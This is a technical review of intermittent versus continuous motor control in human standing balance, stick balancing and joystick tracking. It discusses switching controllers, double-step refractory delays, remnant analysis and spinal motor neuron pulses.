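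The body's motion is easiest to follow on a phase plane, a graph with lean on the horizontal axis and angular velocity (the rate at which the lean changes) on the vertical axis. Two straight lines, the falling line and the approach line, cross at the upright position. For the simulated 60 kg body, a lean of 1 degree is on the falling line if the body is tipping further at 1.37 degrees a second, and the lean then doubles about every half second. It is on the approach line if the body is moving back at 1.43 degrees a second, and the lean then halves about every half second until the body settles upright without help.

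Most states lie on neither line. Solving the equation for a body that starts 1 degree forward, with no active correction, gives these leans:

| Time | Moving back at 1°/s | Moving back at 1.43°/s | Moving back at 2°/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0° | 1.0° | 1.0° |
| 0.5 s | 0.7° | 0.5° | 0.2° |
| 1 s | 0.8° | 0.2° | 0.5° backward |
| 1.5 s | 1.3° | 0.1° | 1.4° backward |
| 2 s | 2.4° | 0.1° | 3.0° backward |

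The slowest body returns partway to upright and falls forward again, while the fastest passes upright and falls backward. But none of the three needs correction for the first half second.

### Why constant feedback can make the body swing

The usual continuous model adds an active torque that depends on the lean and velocity a short time Δ earlier. A gain P sets the response to lean, and a gain D sets the response to velocity. Asai and colleagues set Δ to 200 ms.

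Suppose the body is swinging back at 2 degrees a second. When it reaches upright, the controller is still responding to the body's forward lean of 0.4 degrees from 200 ms earlier, so the P part keeps pushing the body backward. Each late push adds to the swing. The D part opposes movement and can damp the swing, but its response is also delayed.

If the delay is short, the lean 200 ms ago is roughly the present lean minus Δ times the velocity. Treating velocity the same way and writing ω for it, the equation of motion becomes

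(I − DΔ) dω/dt + (B + D − PΔ)ω + (K + P − mgh)θ = 0

The body is stable only if all three brackets are positive. P must supply the missing 20% of stiffness, and D must be greater than PΔ − B to damp the swings but less than I/Δ. These limits enclose a triangle of workable gains, which shrinks as the delay grows and eventually disappears.

If P is a quarter of mgh, for instance, D must exceed about 25 newton-metre-seconds per radian. With a D of 10, the swings grow until the person falls. The stable continuous controller that Asai and colleagues simulated had much larger gains, with P at 80% of mgh and D at 270.

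### Switching off on the way back

Their switching controller uses the same delayed feedback but turns it off for some combinations of lean angle and velocity. In most of their examples, a body leaning 1 degree forward gets no active torque if it is moving back faster than 0.4 degrees a second. If it is moving back more slowly, or tipping further forward, the feedback is on. The boundary speed is proportional to the lean, and the same rule applies in reverse to backward leans.

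With P at a quarter of mgh and D at 10, this controller keeps the body upright, although the same gains would fail under continuous control. When the body tips forward, the torque stops the fall and reverses it. The controller detects the boundary crossing 200 ms late, so the torque continues for that time and adds speed to the body's return. If control switches off when the body is near the approach line, the body continues towards upright without it.

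The body doesn't have to hit the line exactly. If it returns too slowly, it starts to fall back to the same side, and if it returns too fast, it starts to fall to the other side, but the controller can catch it either way. Balance is stable if each cycle ends closer to upright than it began. Asai and colleagues checked this using a Poincaré map, which compares the lean at successive crossings of the boundary. If a lean of 1 degree at one crossing becomes 0.5 degrees at the next, the lean shrinks towards zero, but if it becomes 1.2 degrees, the person eventually falls.

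The switching controller was stable over a much wider range of gains than the continuous one, and it could work even with D at zero. It still needed to sense velocity to determine when to switch. The best value of P was about 60% of mgh, almost regardless of D. Every simulation used a delay of 200 ms, so this robustness applies only to the gains.

In *Intermittent control with ankle, hip, and mixed strategies during quiet standing*, Suzuki, Nomura and colleagues (2012) extended the idea to a body that also bends at the hips. They again found that switching between controllers could be stable when each controller alone was unstable.

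### Does human sway look like this?

The case for switching began with doubts about whether stiff ankles or continuous feedback could explain how people stand. In *Body sway during quiet standing* (2005), Bottaro, Casadio and colleagues argued that stiff ankles could keep a person upright only if muscles were stiffer than they are. Continuous feedback could also keep a person upright, but they thought it needed an unrealistic amount of background noise to reproduce human sway, and that this noise made the simulated sway too jerky. They proposed that standing has a weaker kind of stability, in which the body stays close to upright without ever settling there.

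*Bounded stability of the quiet standing posture* (Bottaro, Yasutake and colleagues, 2008) turned this proposal into a model. Sensory signals don't reliably show which way the body is falling when it is in an area of the phase plane around upright. The controller does nothing until the body leaves that area, then issues a short burst of torque. It sets the burst using a rough internal model of the body, so this version includes prediction, unlike the 2009 one. The paper reported that the model reproduced measured sway in detail despite very noisy sensory signals.

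Asai and colleagues also simulated a version of their model with a small dead zone around upright. Without noise, the model rocked around a slight forward or backward lean, depending on where it started. Noise made it move between the two, which fits the two-peaked distribution of lean angles that Bottaro and colleagues observed.

When people stand, the power of their sway falls roughly as 1/f^1.5 below 0.2 Hz, where f is the frequency, and as 1/f³ above it. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a third below 0.2 Hz and to an eighth above it. The switching models reproduced both rates of decline, while the continuous model's sway had nearly constant power at low frequencies. The continuous model also needed ten times as much noise to sway by a realistic amount.

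Sway spectra make switching plausible, but they don't rule out continuous control with a different kind of noise. Continuous models can produce the low-frequency slope if the noise is stronger at low frequencies, and the switching model no longer produced it when P was large. The paper's direct comparison also shows only one person's sway, recorded for two minutes.

### Pauses with and without a plan

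The event-driven controller described in the last section also stops using feedback for a while, but it keeps moving the hand or ankle according to a plan, whereas the switching controller produces no active torque during a pause. *Intermittent control models of human standing* compares the two on the same pendulum and finds that both keep the body near a path that leads to upright. They differ in when they act: the event-driven controller acts when its forecast fails, and the switching controller acts when the body enters a particular region of the phase plane.

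In the simulations without noise, the predictive controller brought the pendulum to rest, while the version with no torque during pauses left it rocking indefinitely. The 2014 paper's conclusion that zero torque inevitably leads to such rocking is too strong, because Asai and colleagues' controller without a dead zone did settle at upright. The 2014 simulations used a simpler switching boundary, and the paper acknowledges that a better-designed one improves performance.

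Once the researchers added noise, the two kinds of sway looked alike. The predictive controller also rocks when its internal model is wrong. *Is Intermittent Control the Source of the Non-Linear Oscillatory Component* (Loram, Gollee and colleagues, 2022) describes a rhythm of 0.2 to 2 Hz in people's ankle torque that persists without outside disturbance. Either controller, or resonance in a continuous loop, could produce such a rhythm.

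Muscle recordings offer a better way to separate the models. The 2014 comparison cites earlier measurements showing that at least one muscle crossing the ankle is almost always active, and argues that this effectively rules out zero torque. But a switching controller might turn off only part of the muscle activity. One calf muscle, the soleus, could supply steady background stiffness while others switch on and off. The switching rule would then still fit the recordings, but the ankle's stiffness would be partly active, whereas in the 2009 model it is purely passive.

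The two models also differ in how soon a person can make another correction. When a push interrupts the body's return to upright and sends it falling forward, the switching controller responds after its ordinary delay of 200 ms, even if its last correction has only just ended. A controller with a minimum interval between corrections might have to wait longer. The length of a pause in quiet standing is therefore weak evidence of the shortest possible time between two corrections.

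### Balancing a stick

A stick on a fingertip has no ankle spring to slow its fall. If the fingertip stays still, the lean of a uniform 1-metre stick more than doubles in 200 ms, while the lean of the standing body in Asai and colleagues' model grows by about 30%. A delay that is tolerable in standing is therefore much more likely to let the stick fall.

The stick still has an approach line, so a person could in principle stop correcting while it returns. *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum* applied the switching strategy to a stick on a moving cart and tried to improve it until it matched the limits of human performance. The paper also lists competing explanations of stick balancing, including Cabrera and Milton's model of delayed feedback whose strength varies randomly, and other researchers' predictive controllers that allow for uncertainty in the senses. People's irregular movements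 alone don't show which explanation is right.

*Learning an Intermittent Control Strategy for Postural Balancing* provides more direct evidence, because it recorded when muscles were inactive. People balanced a virtual pendulum on a screen by tensing two opposing muscles, and a computer converted the muscles' electrical activity into torques on the pendulum. They learned to let the muscles go inactive when the pendulum was near its approach line, rather than stabilising it by tensing both muscles together, as theories of balance had suggested they would.

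This shows that people can learn to use the pendulum's own motion. It is less certain that they do the same when standing, because the participants had to rely on vision and an unfamiliar way of producing torque.

### A possible switch in the brain

If the nervous system switches correction on and off, it needs a way to choose between pushing forward, pushing backward and doing nothing. Tsugaya, Nakamura and Nomura (2026), in *A Cortico-Basal Ganglia-Thalamic Network Model*, simulated how this might happen in the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions.

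Their network of model neurons controlled a pendulum much like Asai and colleagues'. One population of neurons in the simulated motor cortex promoted forward torque and another promoted backward torque. The first population to reach 50 spikes a second produced its torque, and if neither did, there was no active torque. Sensory signals strongly favoured one population when the pendulum was falling but favoured both equally when it was returning, so the competition lasted longer during the return and the pendulum moved freely.

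The researchers wanted to explain a brain rhythm that a team including two of them had measured in 2023. That team used scalp electrodes on people standing quietly and found that beta-band activity (about 13 to 30 Hz) weakened during each small fall and rebounded during the recovery. The 2026 study simulated everything, including the neurons, the sway and the brain signal. The simulated beta rhythm weakened and rebounded in the same way when control paused, but not when the researchers changed the connections and increased the feedback gains to keep control on almost constantly.

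The beta changes depended on the gains and noise as well as the connections. When Tsugaya and colleagues kept the balanced connections but used the larger gains and more noise, the body moved too quickly through the regions where control should pause, and the beta changes vanished. They also vanished when the researchers cut the simulated pathway from the thalamus to the cortex, or a connection between two parts of the basal ganglia.

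However, the pauses were largely built in, because the researchers chose connections that would leave the competition undecided while the body was returning. They also say their constantly active version was not meant to represent standard continuous models, so its failure is not evidence against those models. The study shows that such a circuit could link switching to the beta rhythm, but not that the human brain works this way.

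### Responses to pushes

People's reactions to being pushed are harder to reconcile with intermittent control. Van der Kooij and de Vlugt (2007), in *Postural responses evoked by platform pertubations are dominated by continuous feedback*, studied people standing on a moving platform. They argued that continuous feedback accounts for most of the response and that intermittent control cannot explain it.

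Safavynia and Ting (2013) used continuous feedback delayed by about 100 ms to reconstruct the muscle activity that follows a disturbance, including small changes in its timing when the disturbance accelerated differently. They also cite an experiment in which the delay from the start of a push to the start of the muscle response was about the same as the delay from the end of the push to the end of the response. A continuous loop would produce these matching delays, but a burst of preset length might not.

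These results are compatible with the switching model in one respect, because a push that tips the body forward puts it in the region where control is on. There the model is an ordinary delayed feedback controller, and it would pause only once the body was returning. Responses to pushes may therefore be weak evidence of what happens in quiet standing, when the body spends more time near the approach line.

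Defenders of predictive intermittent control can also reply that their controller can look continuous. The switching model can't use this defence because, according to the 2014 comparison, a controller with zero torque during pauses can't look continuous.

Van de Kamp and colleagues answer the objection by citing their joystick experiment, in which second responses came late. But a refractory period in controlling a joystick by hand doesn't prove that there is one in standing.

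In *Does the motor system need intermittent control*, Loram and colleagues (2014) propose that continuous and intermittent control operate together. Fast reflexes respond continuously, while a slower loop, limited to about 1 to 2 Hz, selects new responses one at a time. Only the slower loop has a refractory period, so continuous muscle responses to a push do not show that a person can choose new corrections continuously.

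## Whether refractory pauses occur during sustained tracking

If people choose new corrections one at a time, they should be refractory even while their hands are moving. Vince's double-step experiments couldn't test this, because her subjects made separate movements. In 2013 van de Kamp and colleagues repeated the double step with systems that need constant control, and their results are the most direct evidence for refractory pauses in tracking.

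### Double steps on a moving system

The experiment used one zero-order system, one first-order system and two second-order systems. One second-order system behaved like a puck on frictionless ice. The other was the unstable system described earlier, which falls away from the centre like a standing body.

The 13 participants were 22 to 34 years old. After less than ten minutes' practice, all could control the second-order systems for a trial of about 200 seconds. The researchers asked them to follow each jump as quickly and accurately as possible, without telling them its size or direction. For each system, the two jumps in a pair were separated by one of eight intervals, and each interval was used four times, in random order.

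To time the responses, the researchers used the method from Loram and colleagues described earlier, which shifts each jump in time to fit a linear model to the joystick record. Shifting each jump separately would improve the fit even if control were continuous, because noise makes some responses look early and others late, so a better fit alone doesn't show that people are refractory. If they are, the shifts should also be longer for second jumps than for first jumps, and should grow as the interval between jumps shortens.

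Both things happened when the second jump reversed the first:

| System | Mean first reaction time | Mean second reaction time | Longest interval with a late response | Next interval tested | Maximum extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | 176 ms | 233 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 157 ms |
| First-order | 230 ms | 308 ms | 350 ms | 500 ms | 204 ms |
| Second-order, puck | 287 ms | 386 ms | 550 ms | 650 ms | 256 ms |
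| Second-order, unstable | 272 ms | 395 ms | 550 ms | 650 ms | 263 ms |

The maximum extra delay comes from extending a line through the late responses back to an interval of zero. First reaction times didn't depend on the interval. Second reaction times also varied more, with the middle 90% spanning 443 ms on average across all the systems, compared with 260 ms for first reaction times.

The spacing of the tested intervals limits how precisely the refractory durations are known. No intervals between 350 and 500 ms were tested with the first-order system, so the delay could have disappeared anywhere in that range.

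The paper also gives the average of the two reaction times at each interval. With the zero-order system, the first reaction time stayed near 176 ms, so we can work out roughly how late the second response was. The table compares this with a strict 250 ms wait:

| Stimulus interval | Extra delay in people (approximate) | Extra delay with a strict wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms |
| 100 ms | 80 ms | 150 ms |
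| 150 ms | 90 ms | 100 ms |
| 200 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 250 ms | 40 ms | 0 ms |
| 300 ms | 20 ms | 0 ms |
| 500 ms | 0 ms | 0 ms |

People's delays fade out gradually instead of ending at 250 ms. A strict wait could still produce this pattern if some people waited 200 ms and others 300 ms, because averaging them would blur the cutoff. The shortfall at 100 ms is harder to explain this way.

Van de Kamp and colleagues show that the event-driven model can produce many different relationships between the interval and the delay. If only the jumps trigger updates, each millisecond taken off the interval adds a millisecond to the delay. If noise triggers additional updates, the delay grows more slowly, and with enough noise it doesn't depend on the interval at all. They acknowledge that this flexibility prevents a single clear interpretation. The late responses support the model, but the exact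 slope relating delay to interval is poor evidence for it.

With the second-order systems, the delay was longer at an interval of 250 ms than at the shortest interval, 150 ms. The average of the two reaction times was 399 ms at the 250 ms interval and 370 ms at the 150 ms interval with the puck, and 422 ms and 362 ms with the unstable system. A simple queue would produce the longest delay at the shortest interval. The event-driven model can produce a peak at a longer interval if it includes a sampling delay, because two very close jumps then get a single response. The researchers put this sampling delay between 150 and 250 ms.

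### Harder systems and longer pauses

The refractory duration grew with system order, but instability didn't affect it. A small error in the unstable system grows to about 1.8 times its size in 550 ms if nobody corrects it, so a shorter pause would have been useful. People either couldn't shorten the pause or didn't learn to in a few minutes.

Higher-order systems also slowed the first response. From zero-order to first-order systems, the first reaction time rose by 54 ms and the maximum extra delay by 47 ms. From first-order to second-order systems, the reaction time rose by 42 to 57 ms and the delay by 52 to 59 ms. A queue for choosing responses would produce about this pattern, because if choosing a correction takes 50 ms longer, the first response comes 50 ms later and the second waits 50 ms longer.

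The match is suggestive, but it depends on which measure we use. The longest interval at which the response was still late rose by 100 and then 200 ms, much more than the first reaction time did. Changing the system order also affects more than the difficulty of choosing a response, because people have to use the dot's velocity as well as its position and make a longer movement.

The event-driven model's equations don't determine its minimum interval, so the model can reproduce the growth only if researchers set a longer interval for each harder system. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest that people need more time to work out a correction when the system is more complex.

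### What the late responses rule out

The results rule out every linear controller with a fixed delay, whatever its gains, even with ordinary sensory or muscle noise added. They don't rule out all continuous control, and the paper says it cannot formally exclude explanations that nobody has modelled.

One such explanation is the nonlinear controller mentioned earlier, which briefly gives less weight to visual feedback after a large jump. It might respond to the second jump on time but weakly. The analysis can move a jump in time but can't make it smaller, so it would probably fit a weak early response by moving the jump later, which could look like a refractory delay.

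One could test this by averaging many reversals and looking for a small change in the hand's output at the normal reaction time, which would mean the loop was never fully open.

Another possibility is that people have to handle new goals one at a time but can make corrections toward an existing goal without waiting. If so, they should respond late to the second of two target jumps but on time to the second of two pushes on the dot, because the pushes don't move the target. The joystick experiment used only target jumps, so it can't test this.

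### When the target keeps going

The effect of direction is hard for any simple account to explain. With first- and second-order systems, van de Kamp and colleagues found a measurable delay only for reversals. With the zero-order system, people were late for both reversals and jumps in the same direction. The extra delay for same-direction jumps occurred at intervals of up to 300 ms, but its maximum was 78 ms, half that for reversals.

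The researchers suggest that people can adjust a movement without waiting but have to wait before replacing it. Suppose the joystick sets acceleration and the target jumps right. The person plans a push to the right, then a push to the left to brake the dot. If the target jumps right again, the person can keep the dot moving by delaying or weakening the braking push. If the target jumps back instead, the person needs a new plan. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people showed a refractory delay when stopping an ongoing action but not when continuing it.

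This is a serious problem for the event-driven model in its usual form, in which output between updates depends only on the model's forecast. If a person delays braking because the target has just moved, new information has changed the output during an interval that should be open-loop. A sampling delay can combine two jumps into one response, but only if the second jump comes before the sample. It should also combine reversals.

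A queue for responses is still possible if adjusting a movement doesn't require a new choice. Continuous control predicts the prompt response to jumps in the same direction, but it needs a further explanation for the late reversals. The results fit best with a mixture in which people adjust the current movement continuously and choose new movements one at a time.

However, the case for the mixture depends on not finding a delay, and the experiment could have missed one. Each person had only four pairs of jumps at each interval, divided between reversals and jumps in the same direction. Reaction times also varied more than twice as widely with second-order systems as with the zero-order one. A delay of 78 ms, like the one in the zero-order task, might not have been detectable. The researchers acknowledge that their method may be less sensitive to jumps in the same direction, but think it more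 likely that there was no delay. They had tested the method on simulated records with different amounts of noise, and combining the data from the two second-order systems didn't reveal a delay either.

*Spatial Accuracy of Predictive Saccades Determines the Performance of Continuous Visuomotor Action* reports that people usually correct a reach within 170 ms of a target jump. A reach is like a zero-order system because the hand's position directly sets the result, yet people with a zero-order joystick were late even when the target kept going. One difference is that a reach needs only one unexpected correction, while the joystick task required two unexpected responses in quick succession.

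### Tracking with the whole body

Skilled hand movements might be a special case, so the same group tested people who tracked a target by swaying. In *Interfacing sensory input with motor output*, eight people aged 27 to 59 stood in front of a television that showed their head position as a moving ball. They leaned forward or backward to follow a second ball, which jumped up or down twice, with 0.2 to 4 seconds between the jumps.

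The first response took 357 ms on average and the second 431 ms. Second responses were late at intervals of up to 500 ms, and the next interval tested was 800 ms. The delay was about 200 ms at an interval of 300 ms and smaller at an interval of 200 ms, a peak much like the one with second-order joysticks.

The estimated maximum delay depends heavily on the method. Extending the best-fitting line back to an interval of zero gave 145 ms. A steeper line, with the slope that a strict wait requires, gave 465 ms. The paper emphasises that this is close to the 500 ms limit, but the steeper line assumes the strict wait that the experiment was meant to test.

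Eight people each tracked four pairs of jumps at each interval, giving only 32 pairs per interval. To get enough data, the researchers combined reversals with jumps in the same direction, so we can't tell whether direction matters in whole-body tracking. If only reversals were delayed, combining the two would roughly halve the average delay. The maximum delay of 145 ms fits this idea because it is about half the 263 ms found with the unstable joystick system, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to settle the question.

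The study shows that second responses can be late even when people aren't using a joystick. It is weaker evidence about ordinary standing, because people were deliberately following a target rather than simply trying to stay upright.

### Explaining the rest of the joystick signal

Target jumps may themselves cause unusual pauses. To avoid this problem, Gollee and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to counter a continuous disturbance made of 100 frequencies. They had found in 2012 that average responses can't be used to distinguish continuous from intermittent models, so they examined the remnant, the part of the response that isn't linearly related to the disturbance.

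As described earlier, an event-driven controller without noise produced 77 to 87% of the measured joystick power, compared with 8 to 48% for a continuous controller without noise. These percentages compare total power in the simulation with total power in the human record, so they don't show whether the simulated hand moved at the same moments as the real one.

The comparison is also one-sided because it leaves out the noise in people's senses and muscles, which theories of continuous control usually include. A fairer comparison is with the study's third controller, a continuous one with fitted noise, which produced 94 to 99% of the measured power. Its remaining error was about half that of the event-driven controller in three of the four conditions, and about two-thirds in the other.

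This better fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers calculated the noise from the remnant itself, using a separate value at each of 100 undisturbed frequencies. That made a good match at those frequencies inevitable. The disturbed frequencies were more of a test, since the researchers estimated the noise there from neighbouring values, and the match was good there too. The event-driven controller had only three new settings: a threshold for position, a threshold for velocity and a sampling delay. But the researchers also readjusted its underlying controller to match the remnant, so its fit depended on more than those three settings.

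### What counted against the noise

The better test was whether the spectrum of the noise needed to explain the remnant kept its shape when people's instructions changed. With the second-order system, Gollee and colleagues asked people to keep the dot near the centre, to keep it still wherever it was, or to wait as long as possible before intervening. In 1969 the engineers Levison, Baron and Kleinman had found that the noise spectrum kept the same shape, and the same size relative to the displayed signal, across different systems and disturbances. If the noise comes from the senses or muscles, a new instruction shouldn't greatly change it at some frequencies and not at others.

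The amount of noise the continuous controller needed changed with the task. When people switched from keeping the dot near the centre to keeping it still, the controller needed about four times as much noise below 0.1 Hz and hardly any more above 0.3 Hz. When they switched from keeping it still to waiting, it needed about ten times as much noise above 0.15 Hz, with no significant change below that. Differences remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the dot's movements.

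This makes ordinary sensory and muscle noise an unlikely explanation for the whole remnant. It doesn't show that people stopped taking in information, because they might instead have changed how strongly or steadily they corrected errors. For example, someone who no longer cares where the dot is may let it wander and then change their mind, which would add slow movements to the record. The waiting condition is particularly weak evidence about natural tracking, because people were told to correct intermittently. It is more useful as a check that the model can detect intermittent control.

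The event-driven controller passed that check. It made fewer updates when people were waiting. When they kept the dot near the centre, its typical intervals were close to the refractory durations from the double-step experiment. But the minimum intervals in the fitted controller were much shorter:

| System and instruction | Typical interval between updates | Average minimum interval in the fit |
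|---|---|---|
| First-order, keep near the centre | 300–350 ms | 145 ms |
| Second-order, keep near the centre | 550–600 ms | 184 ms |
| Second-order, keep still | 800–1,000 ms | 161 ms |
| Second-order, wait | 1,800–2,200 ms | 202 ms |

The minimum simulated pause is the sum of the 50 ms feedback delay and the average sampling delay. Most of the simulated pauses lasted longer than this because the prediction error hadn't yet reached its threshold. The fitted second-order controller could usually respond at once to a large second jump that came 250 ms after the first, but people still responded late to the second jump at intervals of up to 550 ms.

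The 2017 results are therefore good evidence that people often let small prediction errors pass, but weak evidence that they have to wait half a second after each correction. When people keep the dot near the centre, the typical time between updates matches how long a recent response can delay the next one, but these are different quantities.

### Balancing with a simpler kind of noise

In 2022 Loram and colleagues compared continuous and intermittent models in a balance task, using only a few noise settings. They strapped 14 people to a board that pivoted at the ankles. Electrical signals from the participants' lower-leg muscles controlled the board, which a computer made move like a standing body. Participants kept it upright for 250 seconds at a time, with eyes open or closed, while small simulated pushes disturbed it.

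Only 28% of the control signal followed the pushes linearly. The researchers used three kinds of controller to try to reproduce the response to the pushes, its delay, and the rest of the signal. A continuous controller without prediction responded after 114 ms, while people took 145 ms, and they ruled it out. The other two, one continuous and one intermittent, used prediction.

Overall, the predictive continuous controller (83%) and the intermittent one (82% without noise, 84% with it) fitted almost equally well, and the differences were not significant. If the earlier difficulty was only that the continuous model had 100 noise values to adjust, intermittent control should have shown a clear advantage here.

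The intermittent controller with noise did better than the continuous controller on some details. It reproduced the linear response slightly better, at 89% compared with 85%. People's irregular movements grew suddenly after a push, and the intermittent controller scored 95% for matching the delay before this growth, compared with 76% for the continuous one. The continuous controller's movements were too irregular, while the intermittent controller's were slightly too regular. But the intermittent controller had 22 adjustable settings and the continuous one had 15, which may explain some of its advantage.

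The fit again gave little reason to include a long refractory period in the intermittent controller. The median time between updates was about 600 ms, but the minimum was close to the model's delay of 88 ms. The two pushes in each pair were 0.1 to 4 seconds apart, so the experiment could have tested whether people respond late to the second push. The researchers instead fitted models to the whole record. Comparing the reaction times could help to show whether only new goals have to queue or all corrections do.

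The study also found that how often people update their control can't be inferred from the rhythm of their balancing. The irregular part of the signal had an average frequency of about 1 Hz. In both predictive models, this frequency tended to be higher in trials where the feedback loop's resonant frequency (the frequency at which it amplifies errors most) was higher. It was not related to how often the intermittent controller updated, about 1.75 times a second. So even if people do correct intermittently, counting the swings may measure the loop's resonance rather than the number of corrections.

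### Impulses in the spinal cord

If the brain issues separate corrections, they might leave traces in the motor neurons, the spinal cord cells that drive the muscles. Yanguas Mayo, Pascual Valdunciel and colleagues (2026), in *Spinal motor neuron pools may be partly driven by impulsive common inputs*, looked for moments when many of these cells fired together. They recorded 19 people holding a steady force with a shin muscle and six with a forearm muscle, all at 10% of maximum strength.

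The researchers identified an average of 23 motor neurons per person in the shin and 15 in the forearm. They found about 0.7 possible synchronised events a second in each muscle. This rate is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because they found nearly as many events after shifting each cell's record in time, which destroyed any real coordination between cells. However, the events in the original records were more tightly synchronised. A measure of mismatch in firing times, which is zero when the cells fire in perfect unison, fell to 0.254 in the shin, but only to 0.285 in the shifted records.

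In simulations, brief pulses that reached many motor neurons at once produced a similar value, 0.256. Smoothly varying inputs at three frequencies gave values between 0.278 and 0.291. These results support the idea that motor neurons receive some of their input as separate pulses.

They are only indirect evidence for intermittent control. The researchers didn't record the pulses themselves or their source, and the participants weren't responding to unexpected target jumps or pushes. Yanguas Mayo and colleagues suggest that the pulses could mark the start of new submovements but may also have no function. For example, a sudden sound could trigger a brief signal to the muscles without requiring a correction.

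The event-driven model doesn't specifically predict these pulses either. Its command can change suddenly at an update, but it then follows a smooth plan. The simulated pulses lasted 5 ms each, far shorter than a planned correction. Researchers would need to record motor neurons during a double-step task to find out whether a pulse accompanies each new correction, and whether the second pulse is late when the target reverses.

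### Late responses and moving speed peaks

The continuous model described earlier explains why adding delay slows the bursts in people's movements and makes extra speed peaks appear. A similar controller can match the power in a joystick record with enough fitted noise. It does not explain why people respond late to reversals, or why the fitted noise changes so much with the instructions they are given.

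The event-driven model can explain late reversals if its minimum interval is long. It can also produce much of the remnant without noise, but the fits that showed this used a short minimum interval. The usual version of the model doesn't explain why people respond on time when a target keeps going. The balance study shows that an intermittent controller can have a resonance of its own, so added delay might also move the controller's speed peaks. None of these fits tested whether the delay would move the peaks by the right amount.

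The queue model accounts for late responses and gives a plausible reason for longer waits with harder systems. But it describes only when people choose, not how they move, so it doesn't predict the speed peaks or the size of the remnant. A mixed model, with continuous adjustments and a queue for new movements, could in principle explain all these results. But it would have more free parameters than any of the other models, which would make a good fit easier to achieve and less informative.

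A better test would combine the two kinds of experiment by having people do the double-step task while the dot lags 200 ms behind the joystick. If they have to see the result of one correction before starting another, the refractory duration should grow by about 200 ms. If they only have to finish choosing the first correction, the refractory duration should stay the same, even though the main speed peak in continuous tracking would still fall from about 2 Hz to 1 Hz.

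## What triggers the next correction

A refractory period limits how soon a person can start another correction, but something still has to trigger it. In the models described so far, the trigger is a failed forecast or, in standing, the body's position and speed. Researchers have also proposed a timer, an error threshold, and a process that adds up evidence of error until there is enough to act on. The type of trigger affects how fast people can make corrections, because a timer's schedule doesn't depend on the size of the error, whereas evidence builds up faster when the error is large, so people respond sooner.

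### A sampler on a timer

*The Human Operator as a Sampled-Data System* (Bekey, 1962) proposed a model of compensatory tracking that reads the error at fixed intervals and extrapolates between readings. If the error was 4 mm at one reading and 6 mm at the next, the model's estimate starts at 6 mm and keeps rising at the same rate, reaching 8 mm just before the third reading. The model then applies a gain and a muscle lag to the estimate to produce a hand movement.

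Bekey's model was meant to explain why people's joystick signals have extra power at about 1.5 Hz. According to Young and Stark's review in *Biological Control Systems* (1965), his model and a continuous one fitted people's signals equally well below about 0.8 Hz, but only his reproduced the extra power between 0.8 and 1.6 Hz. His model took a reading every 0.33 seconds, which is close to Craik's figure.

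However, Bekey chose that interval to put the peak in the right place, so the match isn't independent evidence that people take three readings a second. Continuous correction of late errors can also produce a peak, as in the 2019 model described earlier.

Reaction times are a better test because a target jump can come at any point in a timer's cycle. Lemay and Westcott built a model with free-running samplers, and its reaction times were spread evenly between one and two sampling intervals. With a 200 ms interval, for example, they would range from 200 to 400 ms. Young and Stark report that people's reaction times instead cluster around 240 ms, and conclude that the signal itself starts the sampling.

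Wolpert and colleagues also reject a timer, because the rate of corrections changes with the size of the movements and the delay in visual feedback. A timer could still explain these results if it restarted at each new signal and adjusted its interval to the task, but the model would then need an explanation of what sets the interval.

### How short the interval could be

Other modellers chose very different intervals. An early model by Ward used 0.5 seconds, while Lanse (1965), in *Syntheses of a Model of the Human Operator*, began with about 0.15 seconds. Neilson, Neilson and O'Dwyer (1988), in *Internal Models and Intermittency*, based their interval on how long people take to plan a movement, typically proposing 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

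In one model, people analyse what they see, plan a movement and carry out an earlier plan, all at the same time. They plan only one movement at a time and start planning the next when that plan is finished. This produces a regular rhythm in continuous tracking without a separate clock.

Suppose planning takes 100 ms. The person plans a correction for the target's current position during the first 100 ms and carries it out during the next 100 ms. The hand therefore copies the target's movement 200 ms late, and the person starts ten corrections a second. If planning takes 200 ms, the hand is 400 ms late and the person starts five corrections a second.

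Several of these corrections can look like one movement. Neilson and colleagues suggest that people sometimes cover only part of the distance in each interval to improve their accuracy. Someone who covers half the remaining distance each time would reduce a 10 mm error to 5 mm, then 2.5 mm, then 1.25 mm. These three planned movements might appear in the record as one smooth approach to the target.

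The interval can't be inferred from the rhythm of tracking either. In this model, a person who pushes harder than intended makes the loop resonate at a quarter of the planning rate, so a peak at 1.5 Hz would mean six plans a second. In Bekey's model, the same peak would mean only three readings a second. The continuous model's formula also gives the same resonant frequency as this model when the total delay is the same.

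Double-step results are harder to reconcile with such a short interval. A second jump that arrives just after planning has begun should wait at most one planning interval, or 200 ms. Van de Kamp and colleagues found a maximum extra delay of 157 ms with a zero-order system, which is within this limit, but delays of about 260 ms with second-order systems, which exceed it. Neilson and colleagues also assume that people plan how the dot should move and that a separate process works out the joystick movement. If so, planning should take about as long with any system, but the measured delays grew with system order.

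### An error large enough to correct

As Craik pointed out, an error threshold would make people correct more often when tracking a fast target than a slow one. With a threshold of 2 mm, a target moving away at 5 mm a second would trigger a correction after 400 ms, while one moving at 20 mm a second would trigger one after 100 ms.

Navas tested this idea in work that led to a 1968 paper with Stark. Young and Stark report that when a target moved at an unpredictable constant speed, people made about 2.5 corrections a second, and that the target's speed had little effect on this rate. In another test, whenever the hand moved, the computer moved the target by the same distance, so no correction could reduce the error. People responded with a regular staircase of movements about 0.4 seconds apart. A threshold alone can't explain the pauses, because the error was above it throughout.

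Navas therefore combined a threshold with sampling. In his model, the first error outside a dead zone starts the sampler, which then limits how often corrections can follow. The event-driven model's minimum interval, Δ_min, has a similar effect.

When people followed the target moving at constant speed, the joystick partly determined how clearly their corrections stood out. Navas had to add considerable friction and inertia to get clear steps without smooth movement between them. With a spring-loaded stick, people moved smoothly between the sudden corrections. Gaines found with a heavy rolling ball that a heavy control can lengthen individual movements, so the rate of 2.5 corrections a second may not apply to a light control.

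A sensory threshold may also cause small, repeated oscillations, as Bekey (1969) pointed out in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*. The time between corrections then depends on how fast the error grows back to the threshold, so it is a poor measure of how soon the person could have acted.

Wolpert and colleagues' hidden-zone experiment, described earlier, is the most direct evidence for a threshold. They argued that a refractory period alone couldn't explain why narrow hidden zones didn't measurably worsen tracking. If people corrected every visible error as soon as the period ended, even a narrow zone would worsen tracking by hiding some errors and delaying their correction.

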